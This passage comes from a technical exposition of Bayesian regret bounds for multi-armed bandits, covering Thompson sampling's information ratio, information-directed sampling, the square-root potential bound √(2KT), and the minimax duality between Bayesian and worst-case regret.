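The last step is to bound the total information. Write Z_t for the pair (A_t, X_t). The expected value of I_t is the information that Z_t adds about A* to what Z_1, …, Z_{t−1} already gave. By the chain rule for mutual information, these additions sum to the information in the whole history:

E[Σ_t I_t] = I(A*; Z_1, …, Z_T) = H(A*) − H(A* | Z_1, …, Z_T) ≤ H(A*).

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative, so the agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. The result is

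BR_T ≤ √(Γ × H(A*) × T).

The Cauchy–Schwarz step is tight when the agent gains information at an even rate. If an agent with Γ = 5 learns 2.30 nats evenly over 10,000 rounds, it gains 0.00023 nats per round, so its regret is at most √(5 × 0.00023) ≈ 0.034 per round, or 339 in total. If it learned everything in the first 100 rounds with the same Γ, its regret would be at most 34 in those rounds and zero afterwards.

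For Thompson sampling, the entropy of A* is also the entropy of the agent's own choice probabilities, since the two distributions are the same. Qu and colleagues use this fact and skip the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which leaves a bound on the sum of squared regrets:

E[Σ_t r_t²] ≤ Γ × H(A*).

This holds over an unlimited number of rounds. In the example, the sum of squares is at most 11.5, so on average the agent has at most 1,151 rounds in which it expects to lose 0.1 or more.

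### Why Thompson sampling's ratio is at most K/2

To use the regret bound, we need a value for Γ. Russo and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling has Γ_t ≤ K/2 in every round when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Fix a round and drop the subscript t, so that all probabilities are posterior ones. Let p_a be the probability that arm a is best. Let m_a be the expected reward of arm a, and let m_{a|b} be its expected reward given that arm b is best. An agent that knew the best arm would expect Σ_a p_a m_{a|a}. Thompson sampling plays arm a with probability p_a, and its choice depends only on the history and its own random numbers, so it expects Σ_a p_a m_a. The difference is

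r = Σ_a p_a (m_{a|a} − m_a).

Each term compares an arm's expected reward with its expected reward given that it is the best arm. The regret is therefore large only if knowing which arm is best would change the agent's predictions a lot.

The information has a similar form. The choice of arm reveals nothing about A* by itself, so all the information comes from the reward, and I is the average of I(A*; X_a) over the arms with weights p_a. Write D_{a|b} for the divergence of arm a's reward distribution given that b is best from its overall distribution. Since mutual information is an average divergence, we get

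I = Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b D_{a|b}.

The comparison takes three inequalities:

r² = (Σ_a p_a (m_{a|a} − m_a))²
≤ K Σ_a p_a² (m_{a|a} − m_a)²
≤ K Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b (m_{a|b} − m_a)²
≤ (K/2) Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b D_{a|b} = (K/2) × I.

Cauchy–Schwarz for a sum of K terms gives the first inequality. The next one adds the terms with b ≠ a, none of which is negative. The last is Pinsker's inequality, by which the squared difference between two means is at most half the divergence when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by I gives Γ ≤ K/2, and so

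BR_T ≤ √(½ K T × H(A*)).

The factor K/2 is close to the best possible. Under the hidden-arm prior from the lower bound, Thompson sampling's first round has regret Δ(1 − 1/K) and yields about 2Δ²(1 − 1/K)/K nats of information when the gap Δ is small. The ratio of squared regret to information is therefore about (K − 1)/2. For ten arms this is 4.5, and the bound is 5.

The formula for r is the step that requires the agent's prior to be the true one. It weights m_{a|a} by the probability that arm a is best under the true prior, and m_a by the probability that the agent plays arm a. If the agent's prior is wrong, it plays arm a with probability q_a instead of p_a, and the regret has an extra term Σ_a (p_a − q_a) m_a. This term can stay large when there is nothing left to learn. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, if arm 2 is always the better arm, the true entropy of A* is zero but the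 agent loses 0.1 in almost every round. Its ratio is then infinite, so agents with wrong priors need a different analysis.

### What the bound gives for ten arms

With K = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is √(50,000 × H(A*)). It depends on the prior only through each arm's probability of being best. In this table, one arm is the favourite and the other nine share the remaining probability equally.

| Prior probability that the favourite is best | Entropy in nats | Bound on Bayesian regret |
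|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (uniform) | 2.303 | 339 |
| 0.50 | 1.792 | 299 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 165 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 | 62 |

An informative prior lowers the regret bound only moderately. An agent that is 90 per cent sure which arm is best still has about half the bound of one with no idea. The remaining 10 per cent of the probability is spread over nine arms, and the agent may need many rounds to rule them all out. If it always played the arm it thought most likely to be best, its average regret could reach 1,000 when the gaps are as wide as 1.

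Regret can be low even when entropy is high. Suppose one arm always pays 1, the others always pay 0, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Thompson sampling eliminates one arm per failure and loses 4.5 on average, although the bound is still 339. A lower bound in terms of entropy can therefore hold only for the hardest priors with a given entropy. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, prove one of order √(KT × H(A*)/ln K) for agents that gather at least a minimum amount of information. This is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of order √(ln K), so in the worst case regret rises with the entropy, up to that factor.

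Shufaro and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling and two other algorithms on eight arms, one with mean 0.55 and seven with mean 0.45, under a uniform prior. The algorithms that accumulated information faster had lower regret. This does not hold in general, since an agent that played arms at random forever would learn which arm is best and still lose 0.0875 per round on average. The information ratio is useful because it measures regret relative to the information gained.

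The same argument covers several variations on the basic problem. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) gives the bound σ√(2KT × H(A*)) for rewards whose noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Rewards between 0 and 1 correspond to σ = 1/2, and with σ = 1 the uniform-prior bound doubles to 679. If the best arm can change over time, the entropy of the whole sequence of best arms replaces H(A*). In the running example, a single switch at an unknown round raises the entropy about sixfold, mostly because its timing is uncertain, which makes the bound about 2.4 times larger. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies the K/2 lemma to agents that see a context, such as a patient's symptoms, before each choice. The ratio stays at K/2, but the agent must learn the best arm for each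 context, so with C contexts the entropy can be as high as C ln K.

The method gains most when one arm's reward carries information about the others. If the agent sees every arm's reward after each round, what it learns does not depend on which arm it plays. The factor K from Cauchy–Schwarz therefore disappears, the ratio is at most 1/2, and the uniform-prior bound falls from 339 to 107. Linear bandits lie in between. Each arm has d known features, and its mean reward is the inner product of those features with an unknown vector. Russo and Van Roy arrange the quantities √(p_a p_b)(m_{a|b} − m_a) in a K × K matrix. The regret is the trace of this matrix, and the information is at least twice the sum of its squared entries. The squared trace is at most the rank times that sum. The linear structure limits the rank to d, so the ratio is at most d/2. With 1,000 arms and five features, the bound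 on the ratio is 2.5 instead of 500, and the regret bound is 416 instead of 5,877.

### Choosing actions to minimise the ratio

The step from ratio to regret did not use any property of Thompson sampling, so it applies to any agent whose ratio stays small. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that makes the ratio as small as possible in each round. For each arm, the agent computes its expected regret δ_a and the information g_a that a pull would give about A*. It then chooses the probabilities π_a that minimise

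(Σ_a π_a δ_a)² / Σ_a π_a g_a.

Thompson sampling's probabilities are one of the options, so the minimum is at most K/2 and the regret bound √(½ KT × H(A*)) carries over. Russo and Van Roy also prove that some minimiser uses at most two arms, so an agent with ten arms can search over 45 pairs, although δ_a and g_a can themselves take a lot of computation.

Information-directed sampling sometimes has to randomise. Suppose the agent knows that arm 1 has mean 1/2, while arm 2 has mean 3/4 with probability p and 1/4 otherwise. Pulling arm 1 gives no information, so an agent whose choice is a deterministic function of its posterior will play arm 1 forever if it plays it once. Information-directed sampling plays arm 2 with probability p/(1 − 2p) when p is below 1/3, and always when p is at least 1/3. At p = 0.3 it plays arm 2 75 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for Thompson sampling.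 Its information ratio is 0.27, compared with 0.33 for Thompson sampling.

Larger differences appear when an arm is worth playing only for its information. Suppose the earlier problem, with one arm that gives a reward of 1 and nine that give 0, also has an eleventh arm whose reward is 1/(2i) when arm i is the good one. Pulling it once reveals the good arm. Thompson sampling never plays it, because it can never be the best arm, and tries the others one by one until it finds the good one. Information-directed sampling plays it once, with regret below 1, and has no regret afterwards. With 1,000 ordinary arms, Thompson sampling's regret would average about 500.

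An agent's regret also depends on what it tries to learn about. Russo and Van Roy consider a shop that may display any set of products to a customer with unknown tastes. Displaying everything is always optimal, so there is nothing useful to learn. An agent that valued information about the customer's whole ranking would withdraw the favourite product to find out the second favourite. Information-directed sampling counts only information about A*, so it keeps everything on display. The knowledge gradient algorithm, at the other extreme, values a pull only if its result could immediately change which arm looks best. In the two-armed example with p = 0.2, one success on arm 2 would not change which arm looks best, so this algorithm never tries arm 2 and has an expected regret of 500 over 10,000 rounds.

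In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, information-directed sampling had lower regret than Thompson sampling on Bernoulli, Gaussian and linear bandits. It is a heuristic, since it optimises only one round ahead. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) compares it with the optimal plan on discounted two-armed problems small enough to solve. When the two arms are mirror images, every pull is equally informative and the rule coincides with the optimal plan. When one arm is a fair coin and the other is either better or worse, the rule is too greedy and stops pulling the uncertain arm too soon. A variant that minimises regret, rather than squared regret, per unit of information came closer to the optimum on most of the problems tested, but it sometimes explored too much when the effective horizon was longer.

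### The logarithm that remains

For comparing agents with the minimax rate, the entropy in the bound is a defect. Someone who knows the prior can compute H(A*), but a guarantee for every prior has to allow for the case where all arms are equally likely to be best. The entropy is then ln K, and the bound becomes

BR_T ≤ √(½ KT ln K).

This bound exceeds √(KT) by a factor of √(½ ln K), which is 1.07 for ten arms, 1.86 for a thousand and 2.63 for a million. The factor grows without limit as K increases, so the argument does not prove that Thompson sampling attains the √(KT) rate. Information-directed sampling has the same bound, so the argument does not prove the rate for it either.

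The logarithm makes little difference in practice. Bubeck and Liu's bound of 14√(KT) has the right rate, but it is a regret of 4,427 in the running example, and the entropy bound is lower for any K below about e^392. Lattimore and Szepesvári replace mutual information with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence and get a bound of √(2KT), which is lower than the entropy bound when there are at least 55 arms.

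Bubeck and Liu's bound has no logarithm, so the extra factor must come from the analysis, not from Thompson sampling. One sign that the analysis is loose is that it allows for the agent learning all ln K nats. In the hidden-arm problem with a gap of 0.45√(K/T), an agent that spread its pulls evenly would learn at most about 0.4 nats in T rounds, however many arms there were.

Another source of slack is that the entropy measures the cost of finding exactly the best arm, when an almost equally good one would do. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, exploit this for linear bandits. They group the possible instances so that the best arm for one member of a group loses at most ε per round on any other member. The bound then depends on the information needed to identify the group, plus εT for the imprecision. With arms and parameters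 in the unit ball, the result is

BR_T ≤ d√(T ln(3 + 3√(2T)/d)),

which does not depend on the number of arms. But K unrelated arms need K features, so here the bound grows in proportion to K, which is worse than the entropy bound it was meant to improve.

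## Removing the logarithm from the bound

Two different proofs show that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most of order √(KT) under every prior. Bubeck and Liu drop the information argument and compare each arm's true mean with an optimistic estimate of it, which gives a bound of 14√(KT). Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) keep the information argument but change the measure of information, which gives √(2KT).

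### Splitting the regret around an index

An index is a number B_t(a) that depends only on the arm a and the history before round t. A typical index is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. Some algorithms play the arm with the highest index in every round. Thompson sampling doesn't use an index, but we can still use one to analyse it.

Because Thompson sampling plays each arm with its posterior probability of being the best, the played arm A_t and the best arm A* have the same distribution given the history. The history also fixes the index of every arm, so B_t(A_t) and B_t(A*) have the same expected value. Adding one and subtracting the other leaves the expected regret of the round unchanged:

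E[μ_{A*} − μ_{A_t}] = E[μ_{A*} − B_t(A*)] + E[B_t(A_t) − μ_{A_t}].

The first term on the right is the shortfall, the amount by which the best arm's index lies below its true mean. The second is the overshoot, the amount by which the played arm's index lies above its true mean. In the earlier example, with means 0.6 and 0.4 in unknown order, Thompson sampling's expected loss in the first round is 0.1. If both arms have an index of 0.7, the shortfall is −0.1 and the expected overshoot is 0.2. If both have an index of 0.5, the shortfall is 0.1 and the expected overshoot is 0. The two terms sum to 0.1 in both cases.

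Russo and Van Roy proved this identity in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). They point out that it holds for all indices at once, so the analyst can pick whichever index gives the lowest bound. For an agent that acts on an index, the analyst has to use that agent's index.

Their own choice was the average reward plus a bonus of √((2 + 6 ln T)/n) for an arm with n pulls. This bonus is so large that an arm's true mean stays within one bonus of its average for the whole run, except with probability at most 1/T. The exceptions cost at most K in total. In all other cases the overshoot is at most twice the bonus. Summed over an arm's N_a pulls, twice the bonus adds up to at most 4√(2 + 6 ln T) × √N_a, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the square roots √N_a add up to at most √(KT). For T ≥ K the result is

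BR_T ≤ 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)).

With K = 10 and T = 10,000, this bound is 9,592, barely below the 10,000 that an agent would lose by choosing wrongly in every round. Bubeck and Liu quote the result with a smaller constant, as 5√(KT ln T), which is 4,799. Both bounds have an extra factor of √(ln T) because the index must almost never fail in any of the T rounds.

### An index that may fail

Bubeck and Liu removed this factor by using the index from MOSS, an algorithm that Audibert and Bubeck published in 2009. For an arm with n pulls, the index is

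B_t(a) = average reward of a + √(ln⁺(T/(Kn)) / n),

where ln⁺ is the logarithm when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The bonus compares the arm's pulls with T/K, the number it would get if the agent divided the rounds equally. This table gives both bonuses for the running example.

| Pulls of the arm | Bonus with ln T | MOSS bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.39 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
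| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0 |

After 1,000 pulls the MOSS index is just the average reward, which lies below the true mean about half the time. This does little harm because the average of 1,000 rewards is typically off by 0.016 or less. The √(KT) bound allows a shortfall of order √(K/T) ≈ 0.032 in every round, which adds up to order √(KT) over T rounds.

**The shortfall.** Let δ = 2√(K/T), which is 0.063 in the example. Bubeck and Liu accept any shortfall up to δ and integrate the probability of larger ones:

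E[μ_a − B_t(a)] ≤ δ + ∫_δ^1 P(μ_a − B_t(a) ≥ u) du.

For the probability they take an inequality from Audibert and Bubeck (2010), *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*:

P(μ_a − B_t(a) ≥ u) ≤ (4K/(Tu²)) ln(u√(T/K)) + 1/(Tu²/K − 1).

This bound holds for any number of pulls of the arm. In the example, the best arm's index is too low by 0.3 or more with probability at most 11 per cent. The two terms integrate to at most 3.39√(K/T) and 0.55√(K/T). Adding the 2√(K/T) from δ gives a shortfall of at most 6√(K/T) per round, or 6√(KT) over the run.

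Overshoots up to δ add at most δT = 2√(KT) to the regret. For each u > δ, we need to bound the number of rounds in which the played arm's index is too high by at least u. This number depends on the agent's choices, which makes it awkward to bound directly, so Bubeck and Liu count by arm and pull instead. Each arm has at most one n-th pull, so the number of such rounds is at most the number of pairs (a, n) for which the index of arm a after n pulls is too high by at least u.

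For each arm, the proof counts all of the first 3 ln(Tu²/K)/u² pulls, which is 691 pulls for u = 0.1 in the example. After that the bonus is below 0.58u, so the index can be too high by u only if the average reward is too high by at least 0.42u. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of pulls. Integrating over u gives 5.1√(T/K) per arm from the early pulls and about 0.4√(T/K) from the later ones. Summing over the K arms and adding the 2√(KT) for small overshoots gives a total of at most 7.6√(KT).

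The shortfall and the overshoot together come to 13.6√(KT), which Bubeck and Liu round up to 14√(KT). The bounds on the two errors hold on every instance and for any agent. Only the split itself uses Thompson sampling and its prior. (An agent that plays the arm with the highest index satisfies the split as an inequality on each instance, which is why MOSS needs no prior.)

The theorem improved the rate, but it lowers the bound only slightly at moderate T. The constant 14 is below 5√(ln T) only when T exceeds about 2,500, and at T = 10,000 the bound falls by just 8 per cent, from 4,799 to 4,427. Since regret cannot exceed T, the new bound is informative only when there are more than 196 rounds per arm.

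### Changing the measure of information

The entropy argument multiplies the largest possible information ratio, K/2, by the most the agent can learn, ln K. Lattimore and Szepesvári let both numbers depend on a convex function F, called the potential, and look for an F that makes the product smaller.

The Bregman divergence of p from q under F is

D_F(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q)·(p − q).

The Bregman divergence between p and q is the height of F at p above the tangent plane to F at q. It is never negative, because F is convex. When F(p) = Σ_a p_a ln p_a, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

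Let P_t be the list of K posterior probabilities, one for each arm being the best, at the start of round t. The agent's information gain in the round is now the expected divergence between its next posterior and its present one,

G_t = E_t[D_F(P_{t+1}, P_t)],

where E_t is the expectation given the history so far. For F(p) = Σ_a p_a ln p_a, G_t is the mutual information I_t of the original argument.

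The total gain over the run is easy to bound because the posterior is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next round equals its present value. In the two-armed example, the probability that arm 1 is best goes from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4, each with probability one half. An agent that expected its probability to rise on average would already have enough evidence to raise it. So P_{t+1} − P_t averages to zero, the tangent term disappears, and

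G_t = E_t[F(P_{t+1})] − F(P_t).

When we add this up over the rounds, the value of F at the end of each round cancels against its value at the start of the next. Only the two ends remain:

E[Σ_t G_t] = E[F(P_{T+1})] − F(P_1) ≤ diam(F).

Here diam(F) is the difference between the largest and smallest values of F over all probability distributions on K arms. If the squared regret r_t² is at most β × G_t in every round, the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before gives

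BR_T ≤ √(β × diam(F) × T).

### The square-root potential

Lattimore and Szepesvári choose

F(p) = −2 Σ_a √p_a.

Its derivative in the coordinate q_a is −1/√q_a, so the divergence is

D_F(p, q) = Σ_a [−2√p_a + 2√q_a + (p_a − q_a)/√q_a]
= Σ_a (√p_a − √q_a)² / √q_a.

Once an arm's posterior probability reaches zero, it stays at zero and the arm drops out of the sum. F is largest, at −2, when the agent is certain which arm is best, and smallest, at −2√K, when all arms are equally likely. The diameter is therefore 2√K − 2, which Lattimore and Szepesvári round up to 2√K.

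They then show that Thompson sampling satisfies r_t² ≤ √K × G_t in every round. For a given round, p_a, m_a and m_{a|a} mean the same as in the proof of the entropy bound, and p′_a is the probability, after the agent has also seen this round's reward, that arm a is best.

The proof replaces Pinsker's inequality with the Hellinger distance. Let h_a be the Hellinger distance between arm a's reward distribution given that a is best and its overall distribution. It is defined by

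h_a² = E[(1 − √ℓ_a(X))²],

where X is a reward from the overall distribution and ℓ_a(X) is the probability of that reward given that a is best, divided by its overall probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two means differ by at most h_a. Hence

r = Σ_a p_a (m_{a|a} − m_a)
≤ Σ_a p_a h_a
≤ √(√K × Σ_a p_a^{3/2} h_a²).

The last line follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, with p_a h_a written as p_a^{1/4} × p_a^{3/4} h_a, and the bound Σ_a √p_a ≤ √K.

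By Bayes' rule, ℓ_a(X) = p′_a/p_a. A reward that is twice as likely when a is best doubles the probability that a is best. Substituting this into the definition of h_a gives

p_a^{3/2} h_a² = p_a × E[(√p′_a − √p_a)² / √p_a].

Here p_a is the probability that Thompson sampling plays arm a, and the expectation is arm a's term in the divergence between the new posterior and the old one after a pull of that arm. Adding the divergence's K − 1 terms for the other arms can only make the right-hand side larger. The sum over a is therefore at most G_t, so r² ≤ √K × G_t.

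The two numbers are now √K and 2√K, and their product has no logarithm:

BR_T ≤ √(√K × 2√K × T) = √(2KT).

In the two-armed example, the squared regret is 0.01 and the expected divergence of one pull is 0.0143. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.70, below the lemma's bound of √2 ≈ 1.41. The bound is tighter for many arms. Under the hidden-arm prior with a small gap, the first-round ratio is about (K − 1)/√K, which for ten arms is 2.85, compared with a bound of 3.16.

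The square-root potential came from algorithms that have no prior. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi used it in mirror descent, an optimisation method that keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it after every reward, and obtained the bound √(8KT), or 894 in the example. In *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, Zimmert and Lattimore (2019) showed that if we keep the way mirror descent samples arms but replace its update with Bayes' rule, the same potential bounds the Bayesian regret in the same way. For ordinary K-armed bandits, this modified algorithm is Thompson sampling. Like the index in Bubeck and Liu's proof, the potential appears only in the analysis.

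### Comparing the bounds

The entropy bound overtakes √(2KT) at 55 arms because that is where ln K first exceeds 4. For T = 10,000 the three bounds are:

| Arms | √(½KT ln K) | √(2KT) | 14√(KT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 200 | 1,980 |
| 10 | 339 | 447 | 4,427 |
| 100 | 1,517 | 1,414 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,877 | 4,472 | 44,272 |

With ten arms, removing the logarithm makes the bound a third higher, and with a thousand arms it lowers the bound by only 24 per cent. Some of the increase for few arms comes from rounding the diameter up from 2√K − 2 to 2√K. Without the rounding, the bound for ten arms is 370 instead of 447, and it is lower than the entropy bound from 25 arms on.

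The entropy bound also makes better use of an informative prior. Because the telescoping sum starts from F(P_1), the square-root potential also gives a bound that depends on the prior, with 2Σ_a √p_a − 2 in place of the diameter. For ten arms, one of which has a 90 per cent prior probability of being optimal, this bound is 238, while the entropy bound is 165.

The √(2KT) bound covers more kinds of bandit than 14√(KT). Bubeck and Liu's proof compares averages of past rewards with a fixed mean, so it needs stochastic arms. Lattimore and Szepesvári allow a prior over whole sequences of rewards, with A* as the arm that has the highest total. Their proof still works because the posterior for A* remains a martingale and the lemma concerns only the current round's reward. They can therefore extend the bound to adversarial bandits, using their theorem that equates minimax regret with Bayesian regret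 under the least favourable prior.

### Is the logarithm real for mutual information?

The extra √(ln K) might still reflect a real weakness of agents that measure information by entropy, such as the original information-directed sampling. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021) investigated this in *A Bit Better?* and proved that under a hidden-arm prior with a small gap, every agent has an information ratio of at least K/20 at the start. An argument that multiplies the largest ratio by ln K therefore cannot remove the logarithm for any agent.

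But the ratio doesn't stay that high. Suppose there are 1,000 arms, one of them better by a small amount, and the agent's posterior favours one arm and splits the remaining probability equally among the others. Thompson sampling's ratio is about 500 when all arms are equally likely to be best, about 50 once the favoured arm has a probability of 10 per cent, and 2.2 once it has 50 per cent. At that point, 60 per cent of the original entropy is left. The agent gains that remaining information with very little regret, but the entropy argument bounds the regret as if the ratio were still 500.

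Devraj and colleagues turned this observation into a proof. Under the hidden-arm prior with gap ε, Thompson sampling's ratio in round t is at most 8, except with probability at most √(8K/t)/ε. A round in the exceptional case costs at most ε, so the gap cancels, and the regret is at most

√(8T ln K) + 2√(8KT) ≤ 6√(2KT).

The first term still contains a logarithm, but K no longer multiplies it. The constant is poor (2,683 in the running example), and the result covers only this family of priors. They left open whether the same method works for every prior.

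Devraj and colleagues found no sign of the logarithm in actual regret when they ran simulations. With 100 arms, a gap of 0.005 and two million rounds, the bounds for the entropy and square-root versions of information-directed sampling differ by about 1,500. Over 160 runs, the regrets of the two versions differed by no more than statistical error, and both were lower than Thompson sampling's. The pattern was the same with 20 to 80 Bernoulli arms and uniform priors. They also constructed a problem in which the entropy version finds the best action by the optimal binary search, while the square-root version makes a worse first choice. They looked for a problem that favours the square-root version but found none. On this evidence, the square-root potential is better for proving bounds, but there is no reason to prefer it when designing an agent.

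### What the two theorems guarantee

Like the entropy bound, both theorems hold only when the agent's prior is the true one. Bubeck and Liu use this assumption to exchange A* for A_t in the split. Lattimore and Szepesvári use it for the regret formula and for the telescoping sum, which requires the posterior to be a martingale. A posterior from a wrong prior may not be one, because it can drift in a predictable direction.

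The theorems bound only average regret, but this still limits how common bad instances can be. Russo and Van Roy apply Markov's inequality to Bayesian regret in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. It implies that at most a tenth of the prior's probability can fall on instances where the regret exceeds ten times the bound. In the running example that threshold is 4,472, so the theorem does not rule out a one in ten chance of losing nearly half of the maximum.

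For an easy prior, √(2KT) can be far above Thompson sampling's regret, and a comparison with the best possible agent for that prior is more informative. Sellke (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved such a result for arms that are independent under the prior. At any horizon, Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes, meaning pulls of an arm that is not the best, is at most twice that of any other agent. This does not in general extend to regret, because a mistake counts the same whether it adds 0.5 or 0.001 to the regret. It does extend when every mistake adds the same amount. In the earlier example with one arm known to have mean 0.5 and the other at either 0.4 or 0.6, each mistake adds 0.1, so Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most twice the lowest that any agent can achieve.

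## From a bound for every prior to a worst-case guarantee

Thompson sampling has expected regret of at most √(2KT) when the environment is drawn from the agent's prior, whatever that prior is. A minimax theorem then implies that some agent has worst-case regret of at most √(2KT), without assuming any prior. The theorem doesn't construct such an agent, and finding one took further work.

### A game between the agent and nature

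We can treat a bandit problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent chooses a policy to minimise regret and nature chooses an instance to maximise it. If the agent commits first, nature picks the instance on which that policy has the highest regret, and the lowest regret the agent can guarantee is the minimax regret. If nature commits first, it can randomise over instances by committing to a prior Q. The agent, knowing Q, plays the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret under it. The highest regret nature can force is therefore the lowest Bayesian regret achievable under the least favourable prior.

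Moving second never hurts, so the agent pays at least as much when it commits first. The theorem of Lattimore and Szepesvári adds that the two payments are equal:

inf_π sup_x R_T(π, x) = sup_Q min_π BR_T(π, Q).

Here x is a table of rewards, with one entry between 0 and 1 for every arm and round, and Q is a prior over such tables. R_T(π, x) is the total reward of the best single arm in x minus the agent's expected total reward.

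The smallest example has one round and K arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. An agent that picks an arm uniformly at random has expected regret 1 − 1/K wherever the good arm is. No agent can guarantee less, because every agent plays some arm with probability at most 1/K, and that arm could be the good one. Now suppose the good arm is drawn from a prior that the agent knows. Under a uniform prior, every agent finds the good arm with probability 1/K, so its expected regret is again 1 − 1/K. Any other prior gives some arm a probability above 1/K of being the good one, and the agent can lower its expected regret by playing that arm. The minimax regret and the largest Bayes-optimal regret over all priors therefore both equal 1 − 1/K, or 0.9 for ten arms.

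Suppose the same arm stays good for at least K rounds. An agent that tries ten arms in a fixed order loses 4.5 on average under the uniform prior, the lowest possible, but it loses 9 if the good arm comes last. An agent that shuffles the order first loses 4.5 on every instance. Both sides of the theorem therefore equal 4.5, and the agent must randomise to guarantee that loss in the worst case.

The order of moves can matter even when players randomise. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever commits first, even to a probability distribution, almost certainly loses, because the opponent can name a number larger than nearly any the distribution would produce. A minimax theorem for bandits has to rule out this behaviour.

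### How the proof works

With two arms, two rounds and rewards of 0 or 1, the game can be written as a finite matrix. A deterministic policy consists of an arm for round 1, an arm for round 2 after a 0, and an arm for round 2 after a 1. There are eight such policies and sixteen reward tables, so von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games applies. The value is 1/2. The agent can keep its expected regret at or below 1/2 with Robbins's stay-or-switch rule, and nature can force at least 1/2 by tossing a coin to decide which arm always pays 1 and which always pays 0.

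When rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many policies and reward tables. Lattimore and Szepesvári handle this in four steps:

1. They allow only priors that put their probability on finitely many reward tables. Bayesian regret is then a finite sum, and it exists for every policy. A prior may still put all its probability on one table, so for any fixed policy the worst prior is as bad as the worst table.
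2. They replace each policy by a mixture, in which the agent draws a deterministic policy at random before round 1 and follows it throughout. The shuffled search is a mixture of 3,628,800 fixed orders. Every mixture has an equivalent policy that randomises round by round, a relation that Harold Kuhn had established for games in general in 1953. The regret of a mixture is the weighted average of the regrets of its parts, so it is linear in the weights, and it is also linear in the prior.
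3. They show that the set of mixtures is compact, which roughly means that a sequence of agents cannot run off to infinity as the named numbers do. A deterministic policy assigns one of K arms to each possible history, and Tychonoff's theorem makes any such collection of finite choices compact, even if there are infinitely many histories. On a fixed reward table a deterministic policy meets only T histories, so its regret depends on only T of those choices and is continuous in the required sense.
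4. They apply Sion's minimax theorem of 1958. It allows the minimum and the supremum to change places when the function is linear and continuous in each argument, both sets are convex and one of them is compact.

The proof requires finitely many arms but assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Compactness also guarantees that some agent attains the minimax regret, but not that a least favourable prior exists. Such a prior may exist only as a limit, as with the ever wider priors in Kolnogorov's problem with normal rewards.

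*A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) had already used duality to bound regret for agents that see the full outcome after every round. Its proof works backwards from the last round, swapping the order of the two players' moves one round at a time. This gives upper bounds on regret without constructing an algorithm. The swap works because both players know the whole history at every round. A bandit agent sees only its own rewards, so the bandit proof swaps the order in which the whole policy and the whole prior are chosen.

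*Bandit Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Koren and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to use duality to prove upper bounds with bandit feedback. In each round, the agent picks a point between 0 and 1 and sees only the value of an unknown convex loss function there. The best published bound had been of order T^(5/6), and dividing the interval into a grid of arms gives about T^(2/3). The paper proves a bound of order √T ln T with a variant of Thompson sampling on a grid. A low value of a convex function at one point constrains its values elsewhere, so each observation gives information about many arms, and the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of grid points. Lattimore and Szepesvári took the idea of mixtures from this work. They also found that its proof of the minimax theorem omits some details about measurability, a gap they believe can be repaired.

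### Why the prior has to cover whole reward sequences

An adversary chooses a complete reward table, so the matching prior must be a distribution over complete tables. A prior over the arms' means, with independent rewards in each round, can produce only some of these distributions. A bound that held only for such priors would not give a guarantee for adversarial bandits.

Suppose an agent tries each of ten arms 100 times, then plays the arm with the highest average for the remaining 9,000 rounds. On stochastic arms, the trial averages are a fair guide to later rewards. But if arm 1 pays 1 in the first 1,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, arm 2 does the opposite, and the other arms always pay 0, the agent commits to arm 1 and earns 100 in total. Playing arm 2 in every round would have earned 9,000.

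Abernethy and colleagues compare the regret that nature can force when outcomes are independent and identically distributed, when they are independent but their distribution changes, and when they can depend arbitrarily on earlier rounds. Each class contains the one before it, so the forced regret can't fall from one to the next, and for some problems the differences are significant. A changing distribution helps nature only if the agent can't foresee the changes. In one of their examples, the agent guesses a number between 0 and 1 and loses its distance from the outcome. The range is divided into T equal intervals, and the outcome in round t falls in the t-th. An agent that knows this loses 0.25 in total, while the best fixed guess loses about T/4. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret is about −2,500.

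Bubeck and colleagues found that Russo and Van Roy's information argument extends almost unchanged to arbitrary priors over sequences, so the √(2KT) bound holds for these priors too.

An adversarial bound also applies to stochastic bandits. If we draw a reward table from a stochastic instance, the arm with the highest total earns on average at least as much as the arm with the highest mean. An agent whose regret is at most B on every table therefore has regret of at most B on every stochastic instance.

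### What follows and what does not

For every prior Q over finitely many reward tables, the best agent does at least as well as Thompson sampling with that prior:

min_π BR_T(π, Q) ≤ BR_T(TS_Q, Q) ≤ √(2KT).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on Q, so it also bounds the supremum over Q. By the minimax theorem that supremum is the minimax regret, and hence

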